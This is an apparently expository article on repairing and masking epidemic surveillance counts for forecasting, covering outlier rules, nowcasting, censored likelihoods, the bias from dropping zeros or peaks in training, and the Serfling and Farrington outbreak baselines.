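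When the dates are unknown, the forecaster has to guess how to divide the excess. Johns Hopkins Infectious Disease Dynamics' *covid_deaths_and_data* provides an R package, DaCODeBED, with one function that flags the dates when a backlog arrived and another that spreads the excess over earlier dates. It spreads the excess in proportion either to the deaths already reported for those dates or to another series, such as cases three weeks earlier. The package estimates the backlog's size and start date unless the user supplies them.

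For example, suppose a state reports 40, 40, 40 and 160 deaths in successive weeks, and 90 of the 160 occurred in the first three weeks. Dividing the 90 in proportion to reported deaths adds 30 to each of those weeks, so the repaired series is 70, 70, 70, 70. But if cases three weeks earlier had been in the ratio 1:2:3, the second method would add 15, 30 and 45, giving 55, 70, 85, 70. Both series have the correct total of 280 deaths, but the first is flat and the second peaks in the third week. A model would learn different things about the epidemic from each series, and choosing between them requires guessing which deaths the state reported late.

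It is hard to isolate how much a backlog harms forecasts. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* compared ways of combining US death forecasts and found poor results for Ohio, Oklahoma, Nebraska and West Virginia, which all had notable changes in reporting. But results were also poor for Virginia and Oregon, where no such changes were apparent.

### Rolling medians

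If there is no record of what went wrong, a program can look for values that differ sharply from their neighbours and replace them. A widely available tool is epiprocess, an R package from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. CMU Delphi's *R/outliers.R* contains the code, and CMU Delphi's *detect outlr rm* documents the settings. With the defaults, the rolling-median method works as follows:

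1. For each day, take the median of the 21 days centred on it, which are the day itself, the ten before and the ten after.
2. Subtract this median from the day's count to get a residual.
3. Take the interquartile range of the residuals over the same 21 days.
4. Set limits at the median plus and minus 2 times that range.
5. Replace any count outside the limits with the median, and leave the others alone.

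Users can change the window, the multiplier of 2 and the replacement value. They can also work with logarithms, flag all negative counts, or set a minimum distance between the median and the limits.

Because the median and range move with the series, a high plateau does not count as an outlier merely because last year was quiet, as it could under an interquartile-range rule applied to the whole history. CMU Delphi's *Detect and correct outliers in signals* applies this method to a year of daily COVID-19 cases in Florida and New Jersey, with a multiplier of 2.5. It adds two variants that replace the rolling median with a smooth trend, one of which also allows for a weekly pattern. It then takes the median of the three methods' limits, which amounts to a majority vote on whether a value is an outlier.

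The procedure changed 22 of the 730 values. It replaced New Jersey's −8 cases on 19 July 2020 with 320, which is surely closer to the truth, and Florida's 15,300 cases on 12 July with 10,181. The Florida change removed 5,119 cases from the state's total without adding them to any other day. The repaired series is therefore too low, either on the days those cases came from if they were a backlog, or on 12 July if they were new infections.

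The most serious failure occurs at the start of a wave. The latest day has no later counts, so its window contains only that day and the ten before it. Suppose that daily cases have cycled through 90, 100 and 110 for over a month and then rise to 140, 200, 280 and 400 on four successive days. The table shows what the default settings do at the end of the fourth day and ten days later if cases stay at 400.

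| Day | Recorded cases | Median on day 4 | Upper limit on day 4 | Repaired on day 4 | Repaired ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 110 | 167.5 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 180 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 280 | 110 | 202.5 | 110 | 280 |
| 4 | 400 | 110 | 235 | 110 | 400 |

On day 4, the repaired series given to the model does not show that cases have almost quadrupled. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 or working with logarithms still removes the same three counts. Ten days later the medians have caught up and the rule changes nothing, so someone who checks the method on old data will not notice the problem.

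For rare diseases, the default settings can replace every case with a zero. If a county has one case a fortnight, the rolling median and the interquartile range of the residuals are both zero, so both limits are zero too. Setting the minimum distance above its default of 0 prevents this.

A cap on growth alters counts less at the start of a wave. *Modeling and tracking Covid-19 cases using Big Data analytics* limits each day's count to 1.25 times the highest in a recent window, on the grounds that faster growth would exceed any plausible rate of transmission. Cases can still double in a little over three days under this rule. But reported cases can grow faster than transmission when testing expands or many infected travellers arrive together, and the cap would then lower those counts.

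There is little evidence that automatic detection of this kind changes the overall results of a large study. Lopez and colleagues used the same three types of detector on US case counts and flagged at least one day in 686 of 27,489 location-weeks. Their results on forecast performance were comparable when they excluded those weeks and the week after each. However, an average over that many weeks could easily hide a serious effect at the start of a few waves.

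### Human review

Unlike a rolling median, a person can check whether a laboratory announced a backlog or whether neighbouring counties also had a rise. Checking by hand is difficult when there are many series. At the rate in Delphi's example, where 22 of 730 values were changed, 5,000 daily series would produce about 150 flags every day.

*Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes ranking outlying values by importance. Each day, a program lists the top-ranked values from thousands of series for an expert to review. If the expert has time for only 20 of the 150 flags, they check the top 20. The other 130 remain unchecked, so finding nothing wrong in the top 20 does not show that the data are clean. A slow loss of reports may never reach the list, because no single day looks unusual.

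Reviewers can also disagree, or judge an old value differently because they know what came next. Three files in the Johns Hopkins repository can be used to examine this for weekly US deaths. One lists backlogs that people identified by eye, another gives the recorded size and dates of corrections, and the third contains a reference set of outliers.

### Nowcasting

A nowcast estimates what a recent count will be once the late reports are in. Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*. If an authority first reports 90 cases for a week and eventually 100, the reporting factor is 100/90, or about 1.11. If a later week starts with 180 cases, multiplying by this factor gives an estimate of 200.

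Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, do this in stages for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI) in Germany. The first release for a week contains about 75% of its hospitalisations on average, and later corrections become negligible after about three weeks. Let $x_{t,d}$ be the number of hospitalisations in week $t$ that enter the data $d$ weeks after the first release. The factor for the first round of additions comes from the previous $N = 15$ weeks:

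$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{t-i,1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{t-i,0}}.$$

Suppose the first releases over those weeks totalled 15,000 hospitalisations and the additions a week after each release totalled 3,000. The factor is 0.2, so a new first release of 900 should gain another 180, bringing it to 1,080. If the second round usually adds 10% to the count so far, it should add another 108, for a total of 1,188. Wolffram and colleagues repeat this for four rounds.

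They then measure the method's errors in past weeks, using only the data available at the time, and fit a negative binomial distribution to the number of hospitalisations still to come. From these nowcasts they take 39 possible versions of the last four weeks, ranging from low to high. They run the forecasting model on each version and average the results, so the forecast reflects uncertainty about the present.

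Their tests ran from November 2023 to September 2024 with three forecasting models, a seasonal regression and two machine-learning methods. The nowcast gave better forecasts than either using the incomplete counts as they stood or discarding the latest one, mainly at short horizons. For the regression, however, discarding the latest count was slightly better at three and four weeks ahead. Forecasts made with the final counts, which were not available at the time, were only slightly better than those made with the nowcast, or even slightly worse. In that season, a simple nowcast therefore recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to delay. Brooks obtained a similar result for US influenza hospitalisations, where predicting the revisions removed most of the bias from one-week-ahead forecasts.

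German SARI reporting was fairly stable. A nowcast does much worse if delays change, as they often do in a severe outbreak. Suppose first releases are usually 75% complete, but only 50% complete when hospitals are overloaded. Of 1,200 admissions, 600 appear in the first release, and the nowcast divides by 0.75 to get 800, which is a third too low. Susong and colleagues studied dengue reports from 46 countries and territories in the Americas and found that delays grew more with the severity of an outbreak than with its size. Counts took 13.9 weeks on average to settle. In about a tenth of the countries, the first counts were too high, possibly because some suspected cases later failed laboratory tests. The version that Wolffram and colleagues use cannot predict a downward revision, because it does not allow the number of hospitalisations still to be reported to be negative.

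Multiplication fails on zeros here too. Before estimating the factors, Wolffram and colleagues remove any week whose first release is zero, such as Christmas week, when the authority publishes nothing. Filtering by value is safe for a country of Germany's size, but in a small county it would make the estimated factors too low if some of the discarded weeks later gained cases.

### Suppressed counts and doubtful zeros

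When there is no good basis for choosing a corrected value, the forecaster can leave the record as it is and change the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded data. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize this probability. Below, $Y$ is the count before suppression or loss, $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$, and $f(y)$ is the probability that $Y = y$.

Suppose an agency publishes zeros but withholds counts from 1 to 3. A withheld week contributes

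$$P(1 \le Y \le 3) = f(1) + f(2) + f(3).$$

If $Y$ has a Poisson distribution, the probability of a count of 1, 2 or 3 is 0.39 for a mean of 0.5, 0.72 for a mean of 2, and 0.01 for a mean of 10. The withheld week is therefore strong evidence against a mean of 10, even though no one has had to guess the exact count. Statisticians call such a value interval-censored.

The hospital in the previous section, with weekly admissions of 2, 3, 5, 2 and 6, shows the benefit. Each of the three withheld weeks contributes $P(Y \le 3)$, because the HHS code may also stand for zero, and the published counts of 5 and 6 contribute $f(5)$ and $f(6)$. The Poisson mean that maximises the product of all five terms is about 3.4, close to the true average of 3.6. The two published weeks alone average 5.5.

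Modellers need to know whether the code for a withheld count includes zero. For a small hospital with a mean of 0.1, the probability of a count from 1 to 3 is about 0.1, but the probability of a count from 0 to 3 is almost 1. Someone who uses the first probability when the second is correct will overestimate admissions in the places with the most withheld weeks.

Doubtful zeros need a different likelihood. A hurdle model separates the question of whether a place records any cases from the question of how many it records. With $p$ as the probability of a nonzero record $R$,

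$$P(R=0) = 1-p, \qquad P(R=r) = p\,\frac{f(r)}{1-f(0)} \quad \text{for } r \ge 1.$$

Dividing by $1-f(0)$ makes the probabilities of the positive counts add up to $p$. If 70 of 100 weeks have a zero and the other 30 average five cases, the estimate of $p$ is 0.3 and the expected recorded count is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 cases a week. The zeros do not affect the estimated size of the positive counts, so a run of lost reports does not lower it. But the model does not distinguish true zeros from false ones. It predicts the number of cases the authority will record, which is less than the number of people who fall ill if some reports are lost.

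A zero-inflated model does try to separate them. It assumes that a share $q$ of reports is lost and shows up as zeros, while the rest follow the usual distribution:

$$P(R=0) = q + (1-q)\,f(0), \qquad P(R=r) = (1-q)\,f(r) \quad \text{for } r \ge 1.$$

With the same 100 weeks and a Poisson distribution, $\mu$ is about 5 and $q$ is about 0.70. A Poisson count with a mean of 5 is almost never zero, so under this model practically all 70 zeros are lost reports.

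That conclusion depends heavily on the distribution. If cases cluster, with a negative binomial $k$ of 0.5 and the same average in the nonzero weeks, $q$ falls to 0.52 and about 18 of the 70 zeros are true. With a $k$ of 0.1, the expected number of zeros in 100 weeks is 78 even if no reports are lost. The spread of the positive counts helps to estimate $k$, but 30 counts are too few to estimate it precisely. Records of which offices reported are much better evidence, and a forecaster who has them can let $q$ vary with the number of missing offices.

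These models also assume that losses are unrelated to the number of cases. If offices fall behind mainly during outbreaks, the missing weeks are the ones with many cases, and the estimated mean is too low.

The choice of distribution also affects forecasts. Wolffram and colleagues tried a simple Poisson model without seasonality and found that it scored worse than both baselines and that its prediction intervals were too narrow, which they attribute to the Poisson assumption. A version with a negative binomial distribution and a seasonal term did practically as well as their main regression. Because they made both changes at once, the improvement cannot be credited to the distribution alone.

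### Repair with hindsight

A repair that is harmless in a historical chart can invalidate a test of forecasts. In the example of the late deaths, the state reported 40, 40, 40 and 160, and the repaired series was 70, 70, 70, 70. On the repaired series, the persistence baseline at the end of week three correctly predicts 70 deaths for week four. With the data available at the time, it would have predicted 40. The repaired values for the first three weeks include deaths that were not reported until week four, so the forecast uses information from the week it is supposed to predict, a problem called leakage.

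A forecast test can easily use revised data by mistake because public files often keep only the latest version. On 15 December 2020, the Johns Hopkins data log (CSSEGISandData, 2020) recorded a change that spread Texas's probable COVID-19 cases back to 1 November. Anyone who later downloads the file and tests a forecast from 20 November will give the model cases that were not in the data on that date.

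The centred window in epiprocess leaks future data in the same way. When a program cleans a whole series at once, each day's cleaned value depends on data from the following ten days. In the wave above, a test on the cleaned history would give the model 140, 200, 280 and 400, while a forecaster on day 4 would have had 140, 110, 110 and 110. The method would appear to preserve the wave in the test, although it would have erased it in real time.

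Weekday weights can also leak future data into forecasts. Villanueva and colleagues calculated their weights using data from September to November 2020 and tested forecasts from the same three months, so the early forecasts appear to have used patterns from later weeks. The benefit was probably small, since seven average ratios contain little information about the course of an epidemic. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* acknowledges the same issue with its own fixed weights and recommends that real-time users recalculate them at each step from the data available at that point.

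The remedy is to repeat the entire repair for every forecast date, using the data as they stood on that date, which requires saved versions. For *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, researchers themselves began saving the weekly counts in March 2024. The method of Wolffram and colleagues needs at least 30 weeks of saved versions to produce its first nowcast with a measure of uncertainty.

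It is legitimate to score a forecast against a count that was revised after the forecast was made. Wolffram and colleagues score every forecast against the value published four weeks after the first release, which gives each week the same time for corrections. Late reports make that target more accurate without giving the model information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast. Replacing the target with a rolling median is harder to justify, because the median would remove a real one-day surge and a forecast that missed the surge would not be penalised for it.

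## What a model learns when zeros and peaks are left out of training

A forecaster who cannot correct a doubtful value and has no good model of how it arose can still give it zero weight in training. A short calculation shows how this changes the forecasts.

### The mean of the kept values

Suppose that many past weeks look alike to a model because they have the same recent counts, $x$. The model has to choose a single prediction, $f$, for the week that follows. With squared error and a mask $m$, it minimises

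$$E\big[m\,(Y-f)^2 \mid X=x\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$f = \frac{E[mY \mid X=x]}{E[m \mid X=x]} = E[Y \mid X=x,\ \text{kept}].$$

With squared error, the model learns the mean of the kept values. With absolute error, it learns their median, because the best $f$ has as many kept values above it as below it. With a loss designed for the 90% quantile, it learns the 90% quantile of the kept values.

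The mask's effect on the prediction depends on how the forecaster chooses it. If the choice depends only on the inputs $x$ or on chance, the kept values are a fair sample of what follows $x$, and the prediction doesn't change. Filtering by value makes the choice depend on $Y$, the quantity the model has to predict, so the kept values are a biased sample.

The size of the error depends on two shares. If a filter drops a share $d$ of the values, and those values contain a share $s$ of the cases, a true mean of $\mu$ becomes

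$$E[Y \mid \text{kept}] = \mu\,\frac{1-s}{1-d}.$$

### Without zeros

Zeros contain no cases, so $s$ is 0 and $d$ is the probability of a zero, $p_0$. The model learns $\mu/(1-p_0)$.

If a county has no cases in 60% of weeks and 5 cases in each of the others, its mean is 2 cases a week, but a model trained without the zeros learns to forecast 5. Across 100 such counties, the model forecasts a total of 500 cases a week, while the actual total averages 200. The errors don't cancel because they are all overestimates.

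The table shows what a model learns without zeros if cases occur independently, and if they cluster with a negative binomial $k$ of 0.5.

| True mean | Learned mean, independent | Learned mean, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 5.03 | 7.16 |

The learned mean never falls below 1, the smallest count the filter keeps, so the model cannot forecast the end of an outbreak. It also underestimates growth from a low level. If cases occur independently, the learned mean rises only 1.8-fold when the true mean quadruples from 0.5 to 2.

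A model trained without zeros estimates only one part of a hurdle model, the average count in weeks with cases. The other part is the share of weeks with any cases. In the county, that share is 0.4 and the average count in those weeks is 5, so multiplying them gives the correct overall mean of 2 cases per week.

Absolute error causes the opposite problem. The county's median is 0, so a model trained on all the values forecasts no cases in any of the 100 counties. Masking the zeros changes the total from 0 to 500, which is still wrong, though the forecasts may look better because they are no longer flat. The medians of separate counties do not add up to the median of their total, so forecasters who need totals should train on squared error or forecast the total directly.

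### Without peaks

Large values contain more than their share of cases, so dropping them lowers the learned mean. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 1, the interquartile-range rule drops values over 414. The true mean is 165, but the model learns 165 × 0.663 / 0.922, or 119. A log standard deviation of 1.5 raises the limit to 633 and the true mean to 308, but the model learns a mean of 136.

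The median changes much less, from 100 to 91, but upper quantiles fall sharply. The 97.5% quantile, the top of a 95% prediction interval, drops from 710 to 359. About 10% of real counts exceed 359, when only 2.5% should be above the interval.

Dropping peaks does the most damage when recent counts are already high. Suppose a week with 300 cases is followed by 200, 400 or 600 cases with equal probability. The mean is 400. A filter with a limit of 414 drops the 600, so the model learns a mean of 300 and predicts that an outbreak of this size will stop growing. A model flexible enough to fit each situation separately will never predict more than 414 cases, because it was never trained on a larger target.

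A simpler model may avoid this problem. In the outbreak that doubles each week from 1 to 512, a model that multiplies the last count by a constant learns to multiply by 2 even if the forecaster masks the 512. If the 512 is still available as an input, the model forecasts 1,024 for the next week. But real outbreaks don't follow such an exact rule, and the filter removes the weeks when cases grew most.

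### When a mask helps

Masking improves a forecast when the dropped values are artefacts that have nothing to do with the true count. Suppose that a share $q$ of reports gets lost at random and appears as zeros. A model trained on everything learns $(1-q)\mu$, which is too low by $q\mu$. A model trained without any zeros learns $\mu/(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is now the probability of a true zero, and is too high by $\mu p_0/(1-p_0)$. Dropping every zero gives the smaller error if

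$$p_0 < \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If 2% of reports are lost, true zeros must occur in fewer than one week in 51. When cases occur independently, any place that averages more than about 4 cases a week meets this condition. When they cluster with a dispersion parameter $k$ of 0.5, the average must be more than 1,300 cases a week.

Using reporting records to drop only the lost reports would recover $\mu$ exactly in all these places, as long as the losses are random. Suppose instead that one week in ten is a surge with 1,000 cases, the others have 100, and half of the surge weeks' reports are lost. The true mean is 190, but the model learns about 147 even with a perfect record of which reports are missing, because surge weeks are underrepresented in the remaining data. The problem disappears if the model can identify surge weeks from recent counts, since it can then learn from the surge weeks whose reports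 arrived.

A mask for a holiday gap needs to cover both the zero and the spike that follows it. In the daily series 100, 0, 200, 100, 100, 100, 100, dropping both leaves the mean at 100. Dropping only the zero raises it to 117, and dropping only the spike lowers it to 83. A forecaster who drops every zero and applies the interquartile-range rule may well drop only the zero, because an earlier wave in the series can raise the rule's upper limit far above 200.

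Masking can also help when every value is real but there are few of them, because a single extreme count can then distort the estimate. In the lognormal example, the mean of ten random weeks typically misses the true mean by 68 cases. Dropping values over 414 reduces the typical error to 55, although the estimate is then too low on average. With a hundred weeks, the typical error is 22 without the mask and 47 with it. The two errors are equal at about 17 weeks. Models trained on thousands of weeks may still have seen only a handful of comparable outbreaks, so this benefit can matter in practice.

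### The habit in traffic forecasting

Masking zeros is often useful with road sensor data, because an average speed of zero over five minutes on a busy highway is much more likely to mean a dead sensor than a complete standstill. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017) tested a traffic model on five-minute average speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and excluded missing values from its error metrics. Many later studies use the same two datasets, in which a zero stands for a missing value, according to *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022).

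The mask does not exclude every faulty reading. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) notes that communication outages appear as false zeros in Californian sensor data, while other faults produce high or constant readings.

Excluding zeros is still common. *GAS-PFN* (2026) averages its test errors only over nonzero readings. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026) treats zeros as missing and excludes them from the training loss. Its datasets include both traffic speed and traffic flow. Treating zeros as missing is harder to justify for flow, because a quiet road at three in the morning may really have no cars for five minutes.

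Disease counts resemble traffic flow more than traffic speed. Lyu and colleagues tested several models designed for traffic on epidemic data, and their optional training filter also masks zeros. They justify the filter by citing faults in health reporting, so the two fields may have adopted the practice independently. In their Australian COVID-19 data, 52% of the daily values are zeros, and masking those alone would roughly double the average training target.

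### Losses that limit large errors

A mask gives a value either full influence or none. The Huber loss reduces the influence of large errors without removing it. For an error $e$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$\ell_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta,\\ \delta|e| - \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |e| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $\delta$ and linear for larger ones. The size of its derivative, which determines how strongly a value influences the prediction, grows with the error up to $\delta$ and then stays constant.

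Another option is to train on logarithms. The model predicts $\log(1+y)$ instead of the case count $y$, and the forecaster converts the prediction back to a count. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when the count is zero. In training, an error by a factor of two then matters about as much at 50 cases as at 5,000.

The table compares these methods for the county above and for a region that has 100 cases in nine weeks out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth. The mask drops the county's zeros and the region's peaks.

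| Training loss | County (true mean 2) | Region (true mean 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 190 |
| Squared error with mask | 5 | 100 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 100 |
| Huber, $\delta = 1$ | 0.67 | 100.1 |
| Huber, $\delta = 200$ | 2 | 122 |
| Squared error on $\log(1+y)$ | 1.05 | 126 |

With a Huber $\delta$ of 200, each of the region's nine ordinary weeks pulls the prediction down by $f - 100$ and the peak pulls it up by 200, which balance at $f = 122$. If the peak is real, this prediction is 68 cases too low, compared with 90 for the mask. If the peak is an artefact and the true count was 100, it is 22 too high, compared with 90 for ordinary squared error. The Huber loss is therefore a reasonable compromise for a forecaster who cannot tell whether the peak is real.

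A suitable $\delta$ depends on the size of the counts. A $\delta$ of 200 has no effect in the county, while a $\delta$ of 1 makes the loss almost the same as absolute error in the region. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* sets $\delta$ to 1 in the original units, so its model trains largely on absolute error. Applying the same $\delta$ to counties and states treats them very differently unless the counts are rescaled first.

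Newer variants also limit the pull of a single value. In *CTIA-ODE*, Pan, Zheng and Xue (2026) add a term $\lambda|e|$ to the Huber loss. The combined loss limits the pull to $\delta + \lambda$ and is meant to keep anomalies from destabilising training. The added term also moves predictions towards the median, which usually lowers them for surveillance counts. They tested the loss on electricity, weather, traffic and exchange-rate data, but not on disease counts.

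Training on logarithms also lowers the forecast. In the lognormal example, a model trained on logarithms with squared error predicts about 100, the median, instead of the mean of 165. Multiplying by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, corrects this if the distribution is lognormal. Quantile forecasts don't need this correction, because the 90% quantile of the logarithms converts directly into the 90% quantile of the counts.

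Quantile forecasts are also less sensitive to artefacts in the first place. The loss for a quantile level $q$ is

$$\ell_q(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y,\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y. \end{cases}$$

A count above the prediction pulls it up with a strength of $q$, however far above it is. Suppose that 1% of the values in the lognormal example are enormous backlogs. Leaving them in raises the learned 90% quantile from 360 to 380 and the 97.5% quantile from 710 to 872. Masking everything over 414 instead lowers these quantiles to about 260 and 359, which are much larger errors than the backlogs cause.

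### Masks that change during training

A mask can also depend on how well the model predicts each value. The simplest version drops the values with the largest errors. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns against this, because a large error may mean that the value is anomalous or that the model hasn't yet learned the pattern behind it. Early in training, the model has learned almost none of the patterns.

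Its own method uses two masks, which it updates as training proceeds:

1. The uncertainty mask looks at how much the errors for the same target vary. A model that predicts 24 weeks ahead predicts each week up to 24 times, from different starting points. The method computes the variance of these errors, $\hat\sigma_t^2$, and from it the entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\hat\sigma_t^2)$. It drops the targets with the highest entropy.
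2. The anomaly mask compares the main model with a simpler one that has already finished training on the same data. It subtracts the simple model's absolute error from the main model's to get $S$, and drops the targets with the lowest $S$.

For example, suppose the main model misses a week by 100 cases and the simple model by 30. $S$ is 70, which suggests the main model still has something to learn, so the week stays in training. If the main model misses by 400 and the simple model by 420, $S$ is −20 and the week is likely to be dropped. Dropping it makes sense if the cause was a backlog that no model could have predicted, but the first week of an outbreak can produce the same two errors and is then just as likely to be dropped.

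The uncertainty mask may also select outbreaks. The recorded count for a given week is the same each time, so the errors vary only because the predictions do. Forecasts of a peak tend to be low if they are made before the rise and high if they are made during it, whereas forecasts of a summer week barely differ.

The paper combines the two masks with a logical OR. Read literally, this would drop a value only if both masks reject it, so using one mask alone, as some of the paper's experiments do, would have no effect. Presumably either mask can drop a value.

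The method improved accuracy on test data that included the hard-to-predict weeks. One of the eight datasets contains weekly figures on influenza-like illness in the United States from 2002 to 2021. On this dataset, with both masks at their default of 10%, mean squared error in forecasts of the next 24 to 60 weeks fell by 6% to 19% for all six models tested. Random masks of the same size did not help on the four other datasets where the researchers tried them, so it matters which values are masked. The masked models had an advantage, because the researchers tuned the masking shares but left the other settings unchanged.

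These gains are consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, which assumes unlimited data. The paper attributes them to less overfitting, meaning the models no longer memorise noise in the training data. That is plausible, because the whole influenza dataset has only 966 weeks. The gains are also averages over all test weeks, and a model can improve on average while predicting peaks less well.

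One experiment used artificial series made up only of trends and regular cycles, with no noise or anomalies to remove. A 10% uncertainty mask raised one model's mean squared error from 0.030 to 0.157, while a 10% anomaly mask left it practically unchanged.

The paper argues that changing masks are safer for extreme events than fixed ones, because a value dropped at one stage can return later. On hourly data from electricity transformers, the same model had an error of 0.458 without a mask, 0.426 with a fixed mask and 0.415 with a changing one. However, changing masks give outbreak weeks only limited protection. Once the main model predicts an outbreak week better than the simple model does, $S$ becomes negative and the week may drop out again, leaving the main model little opportunity to improve further on it. The paper acknowledges that its masks may remove rare extreme events, and recommends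 further training after deployment where such events are critical.

### Dropping whole samples

Some filters discard an entire stretch of a series instead of single values. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general forecasting model that Salesforce trained on 36 million time series from many fields. To put all series on a common scale, the researchers normalise each training sample using only its first 30%, then train the model on the remaining 70%. They drop the whole sample if the later part differs strongly from the first, because such shifts can make training unstable.

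An outbreak of a new disease is such a shift. Suppose a sample covers 100 weeks, and the first 30 average 10 cases with a standard deviation of 4. If an outbreak later reaches 500 cases, its peak is (500 − 10) / 4, or about 122, standard deviations above the early mean. Almost any threshold would exclude this sample. The model would then learn what follows a quiet period mainly from samples in which no large outbreak followed.

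The filter is more likely to remove samples in which cases rise than samples in which they fall. Suppose another sample starts during an epidemic, with an average of 200 cases a week and a standard deviation of 150, and then falls to 10 cases a week. The later counts are only 1.3 standard deviations below the early mean, so the filter probably keeps the sample. Training data filtered this way would contain more epidemics that end than begin. Seasonal influenza is less at risk, provided the first 30% of the sample includes a whole season.

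It is hard to tell how much this matters for Moirai 2.0, because Liu and colleagues do not state the threshold or how many samples they dropped, and their comparison of design choices does not include a version without the filter. They had reason to filter, since a value of 122 among values near 1 can dominate a training step. Taking logarithms before normalising would reduce the 122 to about 10, which might be small enough to keep the outbreak in the training data.

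## When leaving out past outbreaks is the right choice

Some health agencies need to know how many cases or deaths there would be without an outbreak. They use this number, the baseline, to estimate how many people an epidemic killed or to decide whether this week's count needs investigating. Including past outbreaks in the training data would raise the baseline. A model trained with outbreak weeks masked learns the mean of the remaining weeks, which is the baseline these agencies need.

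### Serfling's regression

Deaths from influenza are hard to count directly because doctors attribute many of them to other causes. In 1963, Robert Serfling of the US Communicable Disease Center, now CDC, proposed a way to estimate them using all deaths from pneumonia and influenza. His method fits a curve to the weeks without an epidemic, extends it through the epidemic weeks, and counts the deaths above it as excess.

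*Estimating the burden of influenza-attributable severe acute respiratory infections* applies the method to weekly French hospitalisations for pneumonia and bronchitis. With $y_w$ as the count in week $w$, the curve is

$$E(y_w) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 w + \gamma_1\cos\frac{2\pi w}{52.17} + \delta_1\sin\frac{2\pi w}{52.17} + \gamma_2\cos\frac{4\pi w}{52.17} + \delta_2\sin\frac{4\pi w}{52.17}.$$

The first two terms form a straight-line trend. The others are yearly and half-yearly waves that together make a smooth seasonal pattern. Before fitting the curve, the researchers removed the epidemics of influenza and of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants.

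Suppose a week in mid-January normally has 1,000 deaths, but epidemics raised the count to 1,300 in two of the past five years. The average of all five years is 1,120. If this January's count is 1,300, the excess is 180 deaths over that average, but 300 over the average of the three ordinary years.

Choosing the ordinary weeks by calendar avoids choosing them by their counts. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends* fitted the curve to US deaths in summer, when little influenza circulates, and got the best fit with June to September. But no winter data support the winter part of the curve, so its height there depends on the assumed shape and on which months count as summer. The method can even give a negative estimate of influenza deaths.

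EuroMOMO, a network that monitors mortality across Europe, fits its baseline to data from spring and autumn because influenza can raise deaths in winter and heatwaves can raise them in summer.

Serfling's method is still in use. *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* applied it to 522 weeks of hospital data from Ecuador and found 50 epidemic weeks, with 77,352 discharges above the baseline.

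### The Farrington algorithm

An agency that monitors thousands of organisms cannot pick out past outbreaks by hand. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) describes an algorithm that does this automatically for weekly infection reports in England and Wales. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues) gives the formulas.

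The algorithm compares this week's count with counts from the same time of year in the previous five years, using seven weeks from each. It assumes that the count $y_i$ in week $t_i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\phi\mu_i$, where

$$\log \mu_i = \theta + \beta t_i .$$

The dispersion $\phi$ measures how much more the counts vary than they would under a Poisson distribution. The algorithm never sets $\phi$ below 1, and it keeps the trend $\beta$ only if the trend is statistically significant.

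After a first fit, the algorithm calculates how far each past count lies from its fitted value:

$$s_i = \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\phi}}\;\frac{y_i^{2/3}-\mu_i^{2/3}}{\mu_i^{1/6}\sqrt{1-h_i}} .$$

This is a scaled Anscombe residual. The power of 2/3 makes the distribution of counts more symmetric, and $h_i$ measures how strongly week $i$ influences its own fitted value. The algorithm then fits the model again with the weights

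$$w_i = \begin{cases} \gamma\, s_i^{-2} & \text{if } s_i > 1,\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ makes the weights add up to the number of weeks. A week with a residual of 3 therefore has a ninth of the influence of an ordinary week. Weeks with unusually low counts keep their full weight.

From the second fit, the algorithm calculates the expected count for this week, $\mu_0$, and an alarm threshold:

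$$U = \mu_0\left[1+\frac{2z}{3\mu_0}\sqrt{\phi\mu_0+\mathrm{var}(\mu_0)}\right]^{3/2}.$$

With the usual $z$ of 2.58, about 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak should exceed $U$. The exceedance score is

$$X = \frac{y_0-\mu_0}{U-\mu_0},$$

where $y_0$ is this week's count. If $X$ is at least 1, the disease goes on a list for epidemiologists, with the highest scores at the top. The algorithm ignores any disease with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

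### How an old outbreak hides a new one

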